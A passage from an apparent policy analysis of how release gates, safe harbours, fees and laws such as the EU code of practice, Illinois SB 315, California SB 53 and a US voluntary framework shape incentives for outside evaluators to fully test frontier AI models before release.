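*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, which legally protect those who follow set rules. This is almost the opposite of more liability, but the two ideas are compatible if they cover different conduct. A safe harbour can protect an evaluator that reports something a developer dislikes, which makes thorough work less legally risky, while leaving the evaluator liable for work it promised and didn't do.

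### No release without every signature

Under a release gate, the developer can't release the model until all five evaluators have signed off on their shares of the testing. If one evaluator is 20 person-weeks short, the public is protected because the model stays unreleased. A team of ten would need two more weeks to finish, so if each week of delay costs the developer $10 million, the shortfall costs it $20 million.

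The developer therefore has a strong reason to help. It would pay $400,000 for the missing work, and might offer better access to speed up testing. This remedy does more than any other to move the cost of a shortfall onto the party best able to prevent it.

It also gives the developer a reason to press for a signature. An evaluator that signs without doing the work saves $400,000 and has the same expected loss of $250,000, so the gap is still $150,000, but the signature now hides the shortfall. Signing in public under a named person's responsibility would close the gap if it raised the chance of tracing to 80%. Pressure from the developer could reopen it, because avoiding the delay is worth 50 times as much to the developer as the testing costs.

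An evaluator could also abuse a gate by finishing its work and then demanding more money to sign. Fees agreed in advance would make this harder. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest terms that could help evaluators resist pressure from developers. The two sides would settle access, independence and legal protection before the work starts. The developer could remove sensitive details from the report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if the missing details affected its conclusions.

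### What existing rules require

Four sets of rules in Europe and the United States deal with outside testing or auditing. They mostly place duties on developers, so they affect the evaluators' condition indirectly.

**The European Union.** The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. The listed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This comes closer to dividing the work by specialism than anything in the American rules, but the code doesn't assign tests to particular evaluators or define how much testing is enough in total.

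The code mainly affects capacity and cost. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time, and the code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A team of six could complete its 20 tester-weeks in that time. If better access also cut the cost of a useful week from $20,000 back to $10,000, a share would cost $200,000. That is less than the $250,000 private loss, so the gap would close without any bonus or penalty, as it would at any cost up to $12,500 a week.

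There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside testing for a model that is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. It can also go ahead without outside testing if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. So the code doesn't necessarily stop a release if every evaluator stays away.

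The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit. The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers of the largest models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

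The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. It doesn't have to test any model for dangerous capabilities. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone involved and describes the method. The developer must then publish a redacted version. These rules should make poor auditing easier to trace, though an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please its client.

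Capacity may also be a problem here. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". They wrote this in July, before Anthropic and Accenture announced plans to invest in evaluation.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The law sets no fine for an auditor or evaluator that does too little, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York both expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, so victims would have to sue under other laws.

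**California.** The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish a report on each model before releasing it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the report must cover the results of risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", so a developer can comply without using outside evaluators. An analysis for the California Legislature puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, including when large developers break their own frameworks.

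Disclosure could still raise an evaluator's private loss by making blame easier to trace, especially if the report lists what each evaluator agreed to test and not just the evaluators' names. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system.

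The White House completed its voluntary framework in August 2026 under an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the federal government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, so it can't serve as a release gate.

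Thirty days is about the same as the European code's 20 business days, but the American figure is a maximum and the European one is a suggested minimum. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests cover only cyberattacks. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government did not disclose the measures it would use or when testing would begin. If the framework contains a coverage target, outside evaluators can't plan around it.

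The director of the National Security Agency sets the danger level and decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres. Because these centres don't depend on developers for money, their assessors would have less to lose by annoying a developer, although they would still depend on the government.

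| | Sets total coverage? | Assigns shares? | Pays for testing? | Penalises a missed share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | No, but suggests a minimum time | No, but calls for outside testing of each serious risk | Developers supply resources; no set fee | Not for evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | Developers pay for a yearly audit of compliance | Fines developers for a missing audit or a broken framework |
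| California SB 53 | No | No | No | Fines large developers for a broken framework |
| US voluntary framework | Not publicly | Government agencies test for cyberattacks | No published payment for outside evaluators | No |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord with the six companies that promised in September to hire outside auditors. It calls for an independent committee of each company's board to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The accord has no legal force, but if it made developers more likely to act on warnings from capability testers too, missing a warning would matter more. If a shortfall added 8 percentage points to the chance of harm instead of 5, each evaluator's private loss would rise to $400,000 and the gap would close.

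The fines in Illinois and California could also give a developer a reason to pay a joint bonus. If a developer wrote into its framework that outsiders would complete 100 tester-weeks before each release, a shortfall would break the framework and could cost it up to $1 million. Paying the five evaluators $750,000 in bonuses would cost less than the maximum fine. But neither law requires a developer to promise any number of weeks, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise fewer. The fine would also be too small to enforce a release gate that a developer had imposed on itself, if breaking it saved two weeks of delay worth $20 million.
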